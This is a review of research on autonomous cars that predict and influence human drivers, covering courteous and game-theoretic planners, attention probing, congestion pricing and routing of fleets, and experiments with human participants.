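L is the length of a vehicle, h is the normal gap, s is the short gap that an autonomous car can leave behind another autonomous car, and α is the share of vehicles that are autonomous. If the vehicles are in random order, a short gap requires two autonomous cars in a row, which happens with probability α². If the autonomous cars are grouped in a platoon, nearly every one of them has a short gap.

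The paper's realistic example has 4-metre cars, normal gaps of 30 metres and short gaps of 11 metres. If half the cars are autonomous, a kilometre of lane holds about 34 cars in random order and 41 when the autonomous ones are in a platoon. The largest possible gain in capacity with these numbers is about 20%, far below the theoretical limit of a doubling. But in a standard traffic formula, a 20% rise in capacity roughly halves congestion delay.

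The autonomous cars first move to their assigned lanes, some of which may be for autonomous cars only. An autonomous car in an autonomous-only lane then looks for a human driver behind it and slows down until that driver moves to the right. Finally, the autonomous cars that remain in a mixed lane form a platoon, for example by swapping places with others in the next lane. This last step adds less as the number of lanes grows. In the realistic example, it adds at most about 9% on a two-lane road and 6% on a three-lane road.

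The researchers simulated 20 cars on two lanes. Capacity was generally between the values for random order and perfect platoons. It was closer to the random-order value when many of the cars were autonomous, because each autonomous car plans around only one driver and treats all the others as fixed. The simulated drivers followed the same kind of reward function that the planner assumes, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the driver model is wrong. The capacity formulas also assume that everyone travels at normal speed, so they leave out the time lost while autonomous cars brake to make people change lanes.

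### Charging the car for inconvenience

The courtesy term in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* makes the driver's losses count in the car's own objective, which the paper writes as a cost, where higher is worse:

C = C_self + λ_c × max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own goals, C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the driver's cost in some alternative situation. Making the driver worse off than in the alternative adds to the car's total cost, but making the driver better off does not reduce it. The paper bases this asymmetry on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

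In simulated lane changes, raising λ_c made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of another driver. When the other driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. It also waited for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, while the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake.

The choice of alternative can matter as much as the weight. The paper considers a world without the car, one in which the car does everything it can to help, and one in which the car keeps doing what it was doing. In one simulation, a driver wants to turn right into the path of the autonomous car. With either of the first two alternatives, the car slows down and lets the driver go. With the third, it drives on without penalty, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. A car that is already driving aggressively can therefore count as courteous if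 it keeps driving that way.

Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience another. In another simulation, the car had to use an oncoming driver's lane to pass an obstacle. With a high enough λ_c, it backed up to block the car behind it from getting in the oncoming driver's way. The paper concedes that this may not be practical on real roads.

The researchers also tested whether people drive as if they gave weight to courtesy in this way. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, with and without the courtesy term, and then predicted 53 others. The predictions with the term were closer to what the drivers had done. This is good evidence that the term helps to predict drivers, but it doesn't establish how courteous a car should be, and the researchers warn against simply copying the weight that people give to courtesy.

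Bansal and colleagues use a simpler remedy. Their car plans both cars' moves together to maximise α × R_R + (1 − α) × R_H, where α is a selfishness factor between 0 and 1. In their tests with people, a factor of 0.6 let the human driver merge sooner than complete selfishness did. The method assumes that drivers will do their part of the plan. Dragan reports that people depart from such plans almost immediately, but that the plans can still be useful if the robot replans at every step.

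Both remedies use a model of the driver's reward to measure the driver's interests. If the model underestimates how much a driver dislikes braking, the car will cut in, and the move will still score as courteous.

### Drivers who don't know the plan

The driver in the 2016 model responds to the car's whole plan, including the parts that haven't happened yet. This is a reasonable approximation over a fraction of a second, since a car can't change course much in that time. It is less reasonable over several seconds, because a real driver can't know what the car plans to do that far ahead.

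Lazar and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that the car keeps replanning. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) found a case where replanning didn't help. They put a car with a two-second planning horizon behind a simulated driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. At every step, the car predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible to make way for it. The driver never did, and the car had to brake abruptly. Each new plan used the driver's updated position but repeated the same wrong assumption about what the driver would do next.

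They also tested the gradient through the driver's response, which measures how much further the driver would give way if the car drove more aggressively. In one simulation, the car started behind a driver in the next lane and had to get in front. With the gradient included, it tried to merge before it had finished passing, and the two collided. Leaving the gradient out made the driving less aggressive. Their car still takes the driver's response into account by predicting the response to its current plan, improving the plan as if that response were fixed, and repeating.

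Their main remedy is to plan at two levels. The upper level looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how the cars move. At each step, the driver sees only the car's current action and responds to that. The planner works backward from the end of the five seconds, calculating how good each situation is for the car if it and the driver both act sensibly from then on. The lower level plans the next half second in detail and uses these values to judge where the car should end up.

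With this planner, the car completed an overtaking manoeuvre that the short-sighted version had abandoned. It first drove up close behind the driver, because the planner predicted that the driver would move over. When the driver didn't, the car changed lanes and passed. It had this alternative ready because the upper level had allowed for the possibility that the driver wouldn't cooperate. Better predictions of the driver make a collision less likely, but the car still began by tailgating because its reward included being ahead of the driver.

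### Drivers who don't respond optimally

Planners can allow for imperfect responses by using the softmax choice model for the driver instead of assuming a single best response. A confidence factor, usually written β, multiplies all the driver's scores and so sets how consistent the driver's choices are. When β is zero, every action is equally likely.

Fisac and colleagues varied this factor in the overtaking simulation. The car overtook when the factor was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver was more likely to cause a collision.

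A car can also learn the factor β during an encounter and lower its confidence when its predictions are wrong. Suppose yielding scores 3 points more than holding course for the driver, and the car considers β = 1 and β = 0.2 equally likely. It then predicts an 80% chance that the driver will yield. Holding course has a 5% chance under β = 1 and a 35% chance under β = 0.2, so if the driver holds course, the probability that β = 0.2 rises from 50% to 88%. The car now predicts only a 68% chance that the driver will yield next time, and should leave more room.

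This is a sensible safeguard because the car doesn't need to know why the prediction was wrong. But it takes effect only after at least one wrong prediction, and on a motorway the first could cause a collision. A car with very low confidence also goes back to waiting for gaps, which is the problem these planners were meant to solve.

The model by Broaddus and colleagues has no reward function and does not assume that the driver acts optimally or knows the car's future plan. It predicts acceleration as a weighted sum of both cars' positions over three seconds, and allows half a second for the driver to react. They fitted a separate model for each combination of traffic situation and type of automated car that had enough data, 31 in all. On a scale where the worst possible squared error is 4, every model's average error was below 1. Always predicting zero acceleration would also keep the error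 from exceeding 1, but all except two of the models averaged clearly below 0.6.

Their results also show that people responded differently to automated cars that drove differently, so even a model that fits well around one kind of car may be wrong for another. The demonstrations for the 2016 probing study came from people driving among simulated cars that followed precomputed routes and never reacted to or probed the driver. The planner then used the resulting model to predict how people would respond to a car that did both.

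### Drivers who change

Both probing methods assume that a driver's style stays the same throughout the encounter. If it changes, the car's earlier observations become misleading. Suppose a car starts with even odds that a driver is distracted, then sees five reactions in a row that are each four times as likely from a distracted driver as from an attentive one. The odds that the driver is distracted are then about 1,000 to 1. If the driver starts paying attention, the car needs five equally strong observations in the other direction to get back to even odds.

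In this example the mistake makes the car too cautious. The opposite mistake, treating a driver who has just looked down as still attentive, is more dangerous. A planner can reduce the problem by assuming at every step that the driver's attention may have changed, which gives older observations less influence.

The car's own behaviour can also change how a person drives. Sadigh and colleagues note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes their reactions. The probing would then alter the driving style the car was trying to identify. The model by Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in which events in traffic change a person's mood, could represent this. Drivers may also adapt over repeated encounters, once they learn that an automated car's nudge is only a test.

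### Planning without a fixed leader

*Driving is a Game* (2025) combines game theory with the learned motion predictors now standard in autonomous driving. The predictor forecasts a fixed set of candidate trajectories for each nearby road user. The planner then goes through the road users in turn, including its own car, and gives more weight to the candidates that respond best to what the others are likely to do. It repeats this so that the weights approach an equilibrium, in which all the road users are responding to one another.

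This removes the fixed roles of leader and follower, so the car no longer assumes that other drivers will accommodate it. The possible responses also come from a trained predictor rather than a handful of features chosen by an engineer. In benchmark tests, the method did better than existing planners in interactive traffic, unfamiliar situations and routine driving. It still assumes that people respond optimally, but only among the trajectories the predictor proposes. If a driver does something else, the car can't identify it by reweighting those trajectories and has to wait for a new forecast.

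## Pricing routes to change how riders travel

A ride service can influence far more people than a single car can. Its fares affect which roads its riders take, which affects how long everyone else's trip takes. In *The Green Choice*, Bıyık and colleagues worked out how a service could use what it has learned about its riders' preferences to set fares that reduce congestion.

### Why selfish routing wastes road capacity

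*Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of driving from Beverly Hills to the San Fernando Valley on a Friday afternoon. Without traffic, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes, the 405 freeway 30 and Laurel Canyon 35. Nobody takes Laurel Canyon until traffic has slowed the other two to 35 minutes. In the resulting selfish equilibrium, people use all three roads, every route takes at least 35 minutes, and Coldwater Canyon's 10-minute advantage has disappeared.

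The traffic model behind this example relates a road's density (the number of cars per kilometre) to its flow (the number that get through per second). On a free-flowing road, everyone drives at the speed limit, so extra cars increase the flow without slowing anyone down. Above a critical density, the road becomes congested. Each extra car then slows the others so much that fewer get through:

free-flowing: flow = v × n

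congested: flow = v × ñ × (n̄ − n) / (n̄ − ñ)

Here v is the speed limit, n is the density, ñ is the critical density, and n̄ is the density at which traffic stops completely. The latency is the road's length times n, divided by the flow. A road can therefore carry the same flow quickly at a low density or slowly at a high one.

Autonomous cars raise the critical density because they need less space:

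ñ = b / (α × h_a + (1 − α) × h_h)

The road has b lanes, and α is the share of its cars that are autonomous. At the speed limit, an autonomous car takes up a length h_a of its lane, including the gap in front of it, and a human-driven car takes up h_h. In the researchers' simulations, cars are 5 metres long, human drivers stay two seconds behind the car ahead, and autonomous cars stay one second behind. At 90 km/h, a human-driven car therefore takes up 55 metres and an autonomous car 30. A lane becomes congested at 18 cars per kilometre if they are all human-driven, 24 if half are autonomous, and 33 if all are.

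The formula assumes that autonomous cars either follow every vehicle closely or form platoons, so it is too optimistic if they can closely follow only each other and the cars are in random order.

### Selfish and altruistic traffic on four roads

The four-road network mentioned earlier has single-lane roads that all connect the same two points. The times and capacities in the table follow from the model by Bıyık and colleagues.

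| Road | Length | Speed limit | Latency when free-flowing | Capacity, all human-driven | Capacity, all autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short street | 1.26 km | 50 km/h | 90 s | 0.42 cars/s | 0.74 cars/s |
| Short highway | 2.51 km | 90 km/h | 101 s | 0.45 cars/s | 0.83 cars/s |
| Long highway | 3.14 km | 90 km/h | 126 s | 0.45 cars/s | 0.83 cars/s |
| Long street | 1.88 km | 50 km/h | 136 s | 0.42 cars/s | 0.74 cars/s |

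Each second, 0.4 human-driven cars and 1.2 autonomous cars set out. If everyone is selfish, the lowest possible average latency is 125.66 seconds, which is how long the free-flowing long highway takes. The short street and the short highway are congested enough to take just as long, and the long street is empty. The researchers proved that in the best selfish equilibrium on parallel roads, the slowest road in use always flows freely and every quicker road is congested enough to match its latency.

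The short street shows how much time this wastes. In one version of the equilibrium, it carries 0.391 human-driven cars per second at a density of 39 per kilometre, and each car takes 126 seconds to travel it. At 28 cars per kilometre, the street would carry the same flow, but each car would take only 90 seconds. Drivers on the other roads would then switch to the short street and congest it again.

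Some selfish equilibria are much worse. In the one the researchers use for comparison, all four roads are congested and each takes 400 seconds. The same 1.6 cars per second arrive, but about 640 cars are on the roads at any moment, compared with 201 in the best selfish equilibrium. No driver can save time by switching roads, because all four are equally slow.

The average falls to 102.85 seconds if riders in autonomous cars will accept a trip up to 50% longer than the quickest one available. All the human drivers and a few of the riders then take the short street, which flows freely. The other riders fill the short highway, and those who don't fit take the long highway. Human drivers take 90 seconds and riders average 107. No one takes longer than in the best selfish equilibrium, where everyone's trip lasts 125.66 seconds. If riders will accept only a 25% longer trip, the average still falls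 to 106 seconds.

The researchers checked these figures in SUMO, a traffic simulator that models each car separately. They had to move some cars between roads because the simulated roads couldn't carry quite as much traffic as the formulas predicted. The average travel times were 374 seconds in the bad selfish equilibrium, 125 in the best one and 104 with altruistic riders, so the simple model was fairly accurate.

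In some networks, a little altruism can greatly reduce travel times. Suppose three roads take 10, 11 and 60 minutes when uncongested, with just enough human drivers to fill the 10-minute road and just enough autonomous cars to fill the 11-minute one. If riders accept one extra minute, everyone arrives in 10 or 11 minutes. Otherwise they crowd onto the 10-minute road, both quick roads become congested, and everyone takes 60 minutes in the resulting equilibrium. Bıyık and colleagues use a case like this to prove that the benefit of altruism has no upper limit. But the case depends on demand that exactly fills both quick roads, and in their four-road network the benefit is 18%.

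### Using fares instead of altruism

Most riders probably won't take a slower road just to help other people, so *The Green Choice* proposes charging less for slower roads. A rider's reward for taking a road is the negative weighted sum of latency and price described earlier. The reward for declining the ride is −ζ × ℓ_w, where ℓ_w is how long the alternative, such as walking, takes and ζ is how much the rider dislikes each minute of it.

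The softmax choice model then predicts what the rider will choose, except that it assumes no one will choose a road that is slower than another without being cheaper, or more expensive without being faster.

In this example, a service has equal numbers of the two types of rider described earlier, those who value time and those who value money. The fast route takes 20 minutes and costs $10, and the slow one takes 30 minutes and costs $6. If everyone travels, about 52% take the slow route. Cutting its fare to $4 raises this to about 62%. The share rises from 23% to 31% among riders who value time and from 82% to 92% among those who value money.

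This is an expensive way to get riders to switch routes. Revenue per 100 riders falls from about $790 to $630, so the service gives up about $17 for each rider who switches. Most of the money goes to riders who would have taken the slow route anyway, because everyone pays the same fare.

If riders can't decline the ride, raising the fast fare to $12 would move as many of them as the discount does, because only the difference between the fares matters, and revenue would rise to about $830. Suppose instead that riders of both kinds can walk, with a reward of −6. At the original fares, 29% of them walk. The discount lowers this share to 24%, while the higher fast fare raises it to 34%.

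A planner who cared only about latency would therefore charge very high fares to keep riders off the roads. To avoid this, Bıyık and colleagues have the planner minimise:

J = average latency − θ × total flow

The weight θ sets how much extra latency the planner will accept in order to serve more people. With θ = 20, for example, one more car per second is worth 20 seconds of average latency. The planner chooses the fares, subject to these conditions:

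- All the human drivers travel, and none of them could save time by switching roads.
- The number of riders on each road matches what the choice model predicts for those fares and latencies.
- No road carries more than its maximum flow.
- Every rider sees the same routes at the same fares.
- Fares minus fuel costs, at 6 cents per kilometre, provide at least a minimum profit.

The planner has to solve for everything together, because latencies and people's choices depend on each other. The researchers start the search for a solution from 100 random points. In their 2021 extension, Bıyık and colleagues proved that the search can skip many possible traffic patterns. If a solution exists and all riders dislike paying more, at least one of the best solutions leaves the slowest road used by human drivers free-flowing. Their 2019 proof had required all riders to have the same preferences.

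### The lowest latency comes from serving fewer people

The table gives all three results of the fare simulation mentioned earlier, which Bıyık and colleagues ran on the four-road network with no minimum profit. They assumed that the service already knew the preferences of its riders, who were copies of five simulated people. The number of riders served per second, out of a possible 1.2, is the total flow minus the 0.4 human-driven cars per second.

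| Weight on flow (θ) | Average latency | Total flow | Riders served | Share of rider demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.41 s | 0.4412 cars/s | 0.0412 cars/s | 3% |
| 20 | 97.03 s | 1.2746 cars/s | 0.8746 cars/s | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 111.28 s | 1.5964 cars/s | 1.1964 cars/s | Nearly 100% |

The 90.41 seconds in the first row is exactly the free-flow travel time on the short street, and the total flow equals that street's capacity with so few autonomous cars. The fares limit riders to the number that fits without slowing the human drivers. They don't steer anyone to a slower road, and the same small number of people could travel just as quickly if everyone chose routes selfishly.

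With θ = 20, the flow and latency match those of a full short street and a full short highway. About 27% of riders stay off the roads, and the average latency excludes the time they spend walking or travelling some other way.

Only the run that served nearly everyone can be fairly compared with the selfish and altruistic benchmarks, since these serve all 1.6 cars per second. Its average of 111.28 seconds is 11% below the best selfish equilibrium and 8% above the altruistic result. Fares therefore achieved a little under two-thirds of the reduction that full altruism could. They probably fell short because they can make a road more attractive but can't assign each rider to the road where they would cause the least delay.

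The choice of θ largely determines who gets to travel. Of these three results, a planner would prefer the one that serves 3% of riders if θ is below about 8, and the one that serves nearly all riders if θ is above about 44. The researchers also tested their fares on 21 people, whose choices sometimes differed from the model's predictions.

### Routing a fleet so that other drivers change roads

A planner can know the best equilibrium without knowing how to reach it. If traffic is in a bad equilibrium, sending autonomous cars along the routes they would take in the best one won't clear the congestion. In *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) trained a controller to adjust these cars' routes every minute as conditions change.

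The controller assigns routes to the autonomous cars directly, without using fares. This changes how long each road takes, and human drivers gradually move to the quicker ones. The share of human drivers who choose a route changes at each step as follows:

new share ∝ old share × exp(−η × estimated latency)

The learning rate η sets how quickly drivers react. For example, if drivers are evenly split between two routes and one is 2 minutes quicker, then at a rate of 0.5 per minute, 73% of the next drivers take the quicker route. The drivers respond only to current conditions and don't try to predict what the fleet will do.

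The controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its score improves when fewer cars are in the road network or waiting to enter it. Each controller trained on 40 million simulated minutes of traffic, in some cases with random accidents that closed lanes for about half an hour.

In most tests, autonomous cars made up 60% of the traffic. When everyone chose routes selfishly, the queue to enter the network usually kept growing. On a small network, a controller that planned four minutes ahead slowed this growth but didn't stop it, and took 32 seconds to make each decision. The learned controller kept the queue stable and decided within a millisecond. It also worked on a larger network with four pairs of origins and destinations, where it chose among the 10 shortest routes for each pair. On parallel roads modelled on Los Angeles freeways, it came close to the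 best equilibrium the researchers could calculate.

In one run with accidents, the controller moved autonomous cars away from a blocked route until the accident cleared, then moved them back. This flexibility is a clear advantage over fares calculated for steady traffic. But the controller learned from simulated drivers who followed one rule, and the researchers leave open how to correct it if real drivers behave differently. The controller also needs a very large fleet whose riders let someone else choose their route. The researchers suggest that a city could arrange this with the fleet's owner.

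### Recommendations and rewards for individual travellers

A travel app can also try to change people's trips without charging or paying them. In *On Influencing Individual Behavior for Reducing Transportation Energy Expenditure*, Mohan, Yan and colleagues designed COPTER, an assistant that suggests another way to make a trip the person usually drives. About 15 minutes before the person would need to leave, it might suggest walking to a bus stop and taking a direct bus.

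COPTER estimates how likely someone is to accept each alternative trip, multiplies this by the energy the trip would save, and recommends the trip with the highest result. It estimates acceptance with a model trained on 78,380 trips by Los Angeles residents, using details such as income, education and the number of cars in the household, which *The Green Choice* avoids using. The model is based on the idea that people find it easier to switch to a kind of transport that similar people use for similar trips.

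The researchers asked 49 regular drivers in Los Angeles how likely they were to accept alternatives to their own trips. People were more willing to accept trips that the model rated as more acceptable, but these ratings explained only about 6% of the variation in their answers. Differences between participants explained much more.

They then simulated Los Angeles traffic with recommendations going to 10% of peak-time drivers. Fuel use fell by 4.6% in the morning and 3.5% in the evening, and congestion delay fell by 20% and 14%. These are large effects for a group that made up about 6% of the traffic over the whole period, but they depend on nearly half the group giving up driving for the trip. The simulation counted "slightly likely" as a yes, and people often say they will change a habit and then don't. The researchers acknowledge the figures may be optimistic.

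In *Learning-based Incentive Design for Eco-Driving Guidance*, Cho, Niazi and colleagues (2024) instead pay people to drive in a way that produces fewer emissions. Each driver weighs emissions against travel time differently, and the operator has to learn each driver's trade-off over repeated encounters. Unlike the planner in *The Green Choice*, the operator can offer each driver a different incentive, within a total budget. In a simulation of 15 cars on a small loop with a traffic light, the best version cut emissions by about 8% and travel time by more than a third.

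### When only part of the traffic cooperates

For about a century, economists have proposed tolls to improve traffic. In the standard theory, each driver pays for the delay they cause others, and selfish drivers then choose the routes that are best overall. Yi and Wei (2026) point out in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* that this guarantee fails if only some drivers respond.

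Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it but only 30 if half do. Selfish drivers all take the second road, so everyone's trip lasts 60 minutes. The best split is half on each road, which gives an average of 45 minutes. If a quarter of the cars are autonomous and consider the delay they cause others, they all take the first road. The other drivers' trips fall to 45 minutes, and the average across all cars falls to about 49.

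On more complicated networks, congestion can get worse when only some of the cars cooperate. Yi and Wei derive conditions under which altruistic autonomous cars reduce total travel time, increase it or leave it unchanged. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that adding altruistic cars always helps on certain networks made up only of roads joined end to end or side by side. The parallel roads in *The Green Choice* are the simplest case, so they are unusually favourable to the method. Yi and Wei's model and the 2024 paper's relate latency to flow more simply than the model by Bıyık and colleagues, so the results don't carry over exactly. But Bıyık and colleagues themselves warn in the 2021 extension that pricing each road using only local information can worsen congestion when people differ in how much they care about price.

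The benefits may also appear suddenly. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) studies stretches of highway where entering cars cross paths with exiting cars. As the share of autonomous cars grows, total delay mostly stays the same and drops only at certain thresholds. A small trial on such a road might find no benefit even if a larger fleet would reduce delay.

According to *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026), most research on tolls treats traffic as a steady flow, which is often too crude because it ignores how vehicles move through a network over time. The fares in *The Green Choice* have the same weakness, since the service calculates them for constant demand.

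Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, avoid some of these simplifications by simulating individual cars on the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. Autonomous cars learn their routes by trial and error, using this reward:

reward = −own travel time − β × delay caused to others

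The researchers measure the delay a car causes by running the simulation again without it. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of the cars autonomous and all of them selfish (β = 0), human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer than before the autonomous cars arrived. With β = 0.1, the increase was 1.1%, and the average saving across all vehicles rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers slightly more but made both the autonomous cars and traffic as a whole slower than with β = 0.1.

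The researchers also report that autonomous cars do better when they consider others. The evidence for this is weak, because their average time saving rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, far less than the variation between runs. When only the most influential tenth of the autonomous cars considered others, those cars became 0.2% slower than before, while the selfish ones became 4.2% faster. An owner would therefore have a reason to leave this feature off and benefit from other people's cars using it.

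Human drivers in this simulation keep their old habits after the autonomous cars arrive, whereas those in the study by Lazar and colleagues change roads in response. Real drivers would probably adapt somewhat, which could reduce the harm that selfish fleets cause them.

None of these methods accounts for people who start driving because the roads have improved. *The Green Choice* assumes a fixed number of human drivers, although Bıyık and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption. In their altruistic benchmark, human drivers have the quickest road almost to themselves and pay no fare to use it. If this persuaded some riders to drive their own cars, more human drivers would use that road, and the service would have to move or turn away more of its remaining riders to keep it free-flowing.

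The fares also depend on a single planner trying to reduce everyone's latency. The researchers show how to include autonomous cars outside the planner's control by treating them as selfish, but they don't model services competing for the same riders. If one service raised its fares to keep a road clear, a competitor could fill the space with its own cars.

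## Experiments with human participants

Most of the results so far come from simulated people who follow the rule the algorithm assumes. Experiments with real participants test whether people's answers, driving and route choices follow these rules closely enough for the algorithms to work. Most experiments had between 8 and 50 participants, who drove in simulators or answered questions on a screen.

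### Learning how people want a car to drive

Sadigh and colleagues tested their 2017 query method on people as well as on simulated drivers. Each participant answered 10 questions, each a choice between two short simulated drives. The researchers then generated driving from the learned weights and asked participants to rate it on a seven-point scale. They used ratings because a real person, unlike a simulated driver, has no known true weights to compare with the learned ones.

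Participants also rated driving from two altered versions of the weights learned for them, one changed slightly and the other a lot. The comparison with the heavily altered weights was a basic check that the method had learned something. The slightly altered weights were a harder test because they produce similar driving and could easily have turned out better. Participants preferred the driving from the unaltered weights.

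This shows that people can answer the questions well enough to get driving they like, but not that the driving was tailored to them, because most participants ended up with similar weights. The procedure may have contributed to this similarity, along with the limits of the features and the simulator. Everyone started from the same reference distribution, and ten two-option answers provide at most 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 sets of weights, or only four levels for each of the five features. If most people like roughly the same sensible driving, weights near the starting point would beat altered ones without reflecting anything about the individual. A better test of personalisation would be to have participants rate driving based on one another's weights.

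Basu and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask people for a reason as well as a choice. In a pilot, they estimated each person's weights and then asked new questions about different traffic scenes. The consistency factor β, which measures how closely the answers followed those weights, averaged 1.6 when people only chose between trajectories and 5.65 when they also gave a reason. If two trajectories differ in score by 0.5, people with these values of β pick the higher-scoring one 69% and 94% of the time, respectively.

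Participants also felt that giving reasons made them better at comparing trajectories, with an average agreement of 6 out of 7. But the questions may also have been easier, because the two trajectories differed in only a few features. Asking the same questions with and without a request for a reason would have separated the two explanations.

The problem also affects the simulations of imperfect users. Basu and colleagues made simulated users choose more consistently when giving reasons, and so assumed part of the advantage they were trying to measure. The simulations with perfectly consistent users don't have this flaw, and reasons helped there too.

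In the main laboratory study, participants preferred the car that had learned from choices and reasons to the one that had learned from choices alone, and they reported a better experience training it. This study is more convincing than the pilot because participants judged the resulting driving directly. However, Basu and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of questions, and a question that also asks for a reason takes more effort to answer. The advantage might be smaller if both methods took the same amount of participants' time.

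Basu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. The result suggests that people misjudge their own driving. They wanted the car to drive the way they thought they drove, but they actually drove more aggressively. A car that accurately copied their driving would have been too aggressive for them, even though it did what they asked. A company therefore can't check the preferences it has learned for a passenger by comparing them with how the passenger drives.

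Watching a clip may not be a reliable guide to people's preferences either. Someone who likes how a brisk lane change looks on a screen might dislike how it feels from the passenger seat.

### Getting drivers to slow down, change lanes or go first

Sadigh and colleagues tested the 2016 planner on eight men and two women, all licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that shows the road from above. In the control drives, the autonomous car's reward covered only its own driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the other drives, the researchers added a bonus for having a particular effect on the participant and measured how much of that effect the car achieved.

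| Intended effect | What the car did | What participants did | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Move the driver left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Let the driver cross first | Backed up slightly at the intersection | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

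The test statistics compare the difference between the two kinds of drive with the ordinary variation in people's driving. If the bonus had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. Each test used well over 100 observations, but they all came from the same ten people. The results are strong evidence that the car influenced these drivers and much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

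The merging result isn't very surprising, since most people brake when a car cuts in front of them. In the control drives, the car left the participant's path clear. The researchers didn't compare the planner with a simple instruction to merge in front of the participant, so the result doesn't show that the car needed a learned reward function to slow people down.

The intersection result is more impressive. Drivers rarely see a car give way by reversing a little, yet participants understood the move well enough to go first. In the control drives, they generally crossed second.

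Participants responded in the intended direction, but not exactly as the model predicted. When the car merged, for example, their speeds differed from those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. A car can correct for some of these differences by replanning, but relying on such a model to justify a small safety margin would be risky.

The experiments also measured success only by the car's reward. In the merging test, that reward penalised the participant's speed, so someone who braked hard in alarm would have counted as a greater success than someone who eased off comfortably.

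### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

In the probing study by Sadigh and colleagues, eight participants aged 21 to 26 drove in the same type of simulator. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a mobile phone, and met either a car that probed them or one that only watched. Each person drove under all four combinations, in an order that varied between participants so that practice wouldn't favour any one combination. The researchers recorded the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive.

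On average, this probability was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing improved both estimates, raising the probability for attentive drivers and lowering it for distracted ones.

The drivers' reactions explain the improvement. When the car nudged toward their lane or braked in front of them, attentive drivers tended to keep a larger distance than distracted ones. When it inched into an intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it through. Attentive and distracted drivers behaved much more alike around the car that only observed them.

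This is good evidence that a provoked reaction can reveal more than ordinary driving does. But the car had an easier task than it would have on a road, because it only had to distinguish two states, and the researchers had told participants which one to be in. A real driver may glance at a phone for two seconds, or see the car and refuse to give way. The statistical tests used the car's estimates from many moments in each drive. Estimates made a moment apart are nearly identical, so the very small p-values probably make the evidence from eight people look stronger than it is.

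The experiments also showed that the car's ordinary reward, which balances safety against reaching its goal, did not always prevent unsafe driving. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle, collided with it or left the road.

Eight participants are too few to show much about safety. Even if all eight had reacted safely to a probe, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 31% of drivers reacting dangerously.

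Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that some may react badly. Annoyance could also make the method less accurate. If an irritated driver refuses to make room, the car may infer that the driver hasn't seen it.

### Whether influence lasts

Drivers who meet such cars every day may learn how they behave. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues first published an experiment on this in 2023 and report it again in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025). The autonomous car used the same game-theoretic approach as the 2016 planner and treated every encounter as a separate game.

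Ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others took part online. Everyone met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the participant down without a collision:

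r_R = −v_H − 10 × (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0)

Here v_H is the participant's speed. Participants earned points for making progress along the road, and lost points for leaving it and 100 points for a collision. They could see their score throughout. The car's model of them used the same scoring, so the planner had the exact objective that participants were supposed to pursue.

The car influenced people at first, but the effect faded. By the last encounter, online participants passed the car more often than they had at the start, and in-person drivers got further along the road in all three settings. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The online change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants at the roundabout may have thought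 they had the right of way.

Sagheb and colleagues had participants practise without the autonomous car until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so the increase in progress was probably a response to the car rather than a result of getting better at the simulator. They also cite earlier research in which robots quickly lost their influence in a simple repeated driving task.

It can be dangerous if the car's influence on drivers fades but its model of them doesn't change. A driver who expects the car to merge may speed up to close the gap while the car still predicts that the driver will brake, so both would be heading for the same space.

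It is harder to tell how quickly influence would fade on real roads. Suppose that passing the car earns a participant 10 more points than yielding. With a 100-point penalty, passing is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below 10%. If a collision were 100 times as bad, the chance would have to be below 0.1%. Real drivers therefore have more reason to keep yielding even after they work out what the car is doing. The experiment also set the car's goal directly against the participant's. People may cooperate for longer with a car that slows them briefly to merge, because they lose little by letting it in.

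Sagheb and colleagues then developed a planner that predicts how a driver's strategy will change in response to the car. They tested it with 20 people in a driving simulator, and the general approach with 11 people who interacted with a drone. Over more than 25 encounters, their approach maintained its influence better than existing methods. Drivers therefore can't rely on experience to protect them from unwanted influence, since a planner can learn from the same encounters.

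The researchers count a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it improves the robot's performance. This definition is suitable for testing whether the planner works, but it leaves out side effects. For example, it wouldn't show whether repeated merging made drivers more aggressive toward other people on the road.

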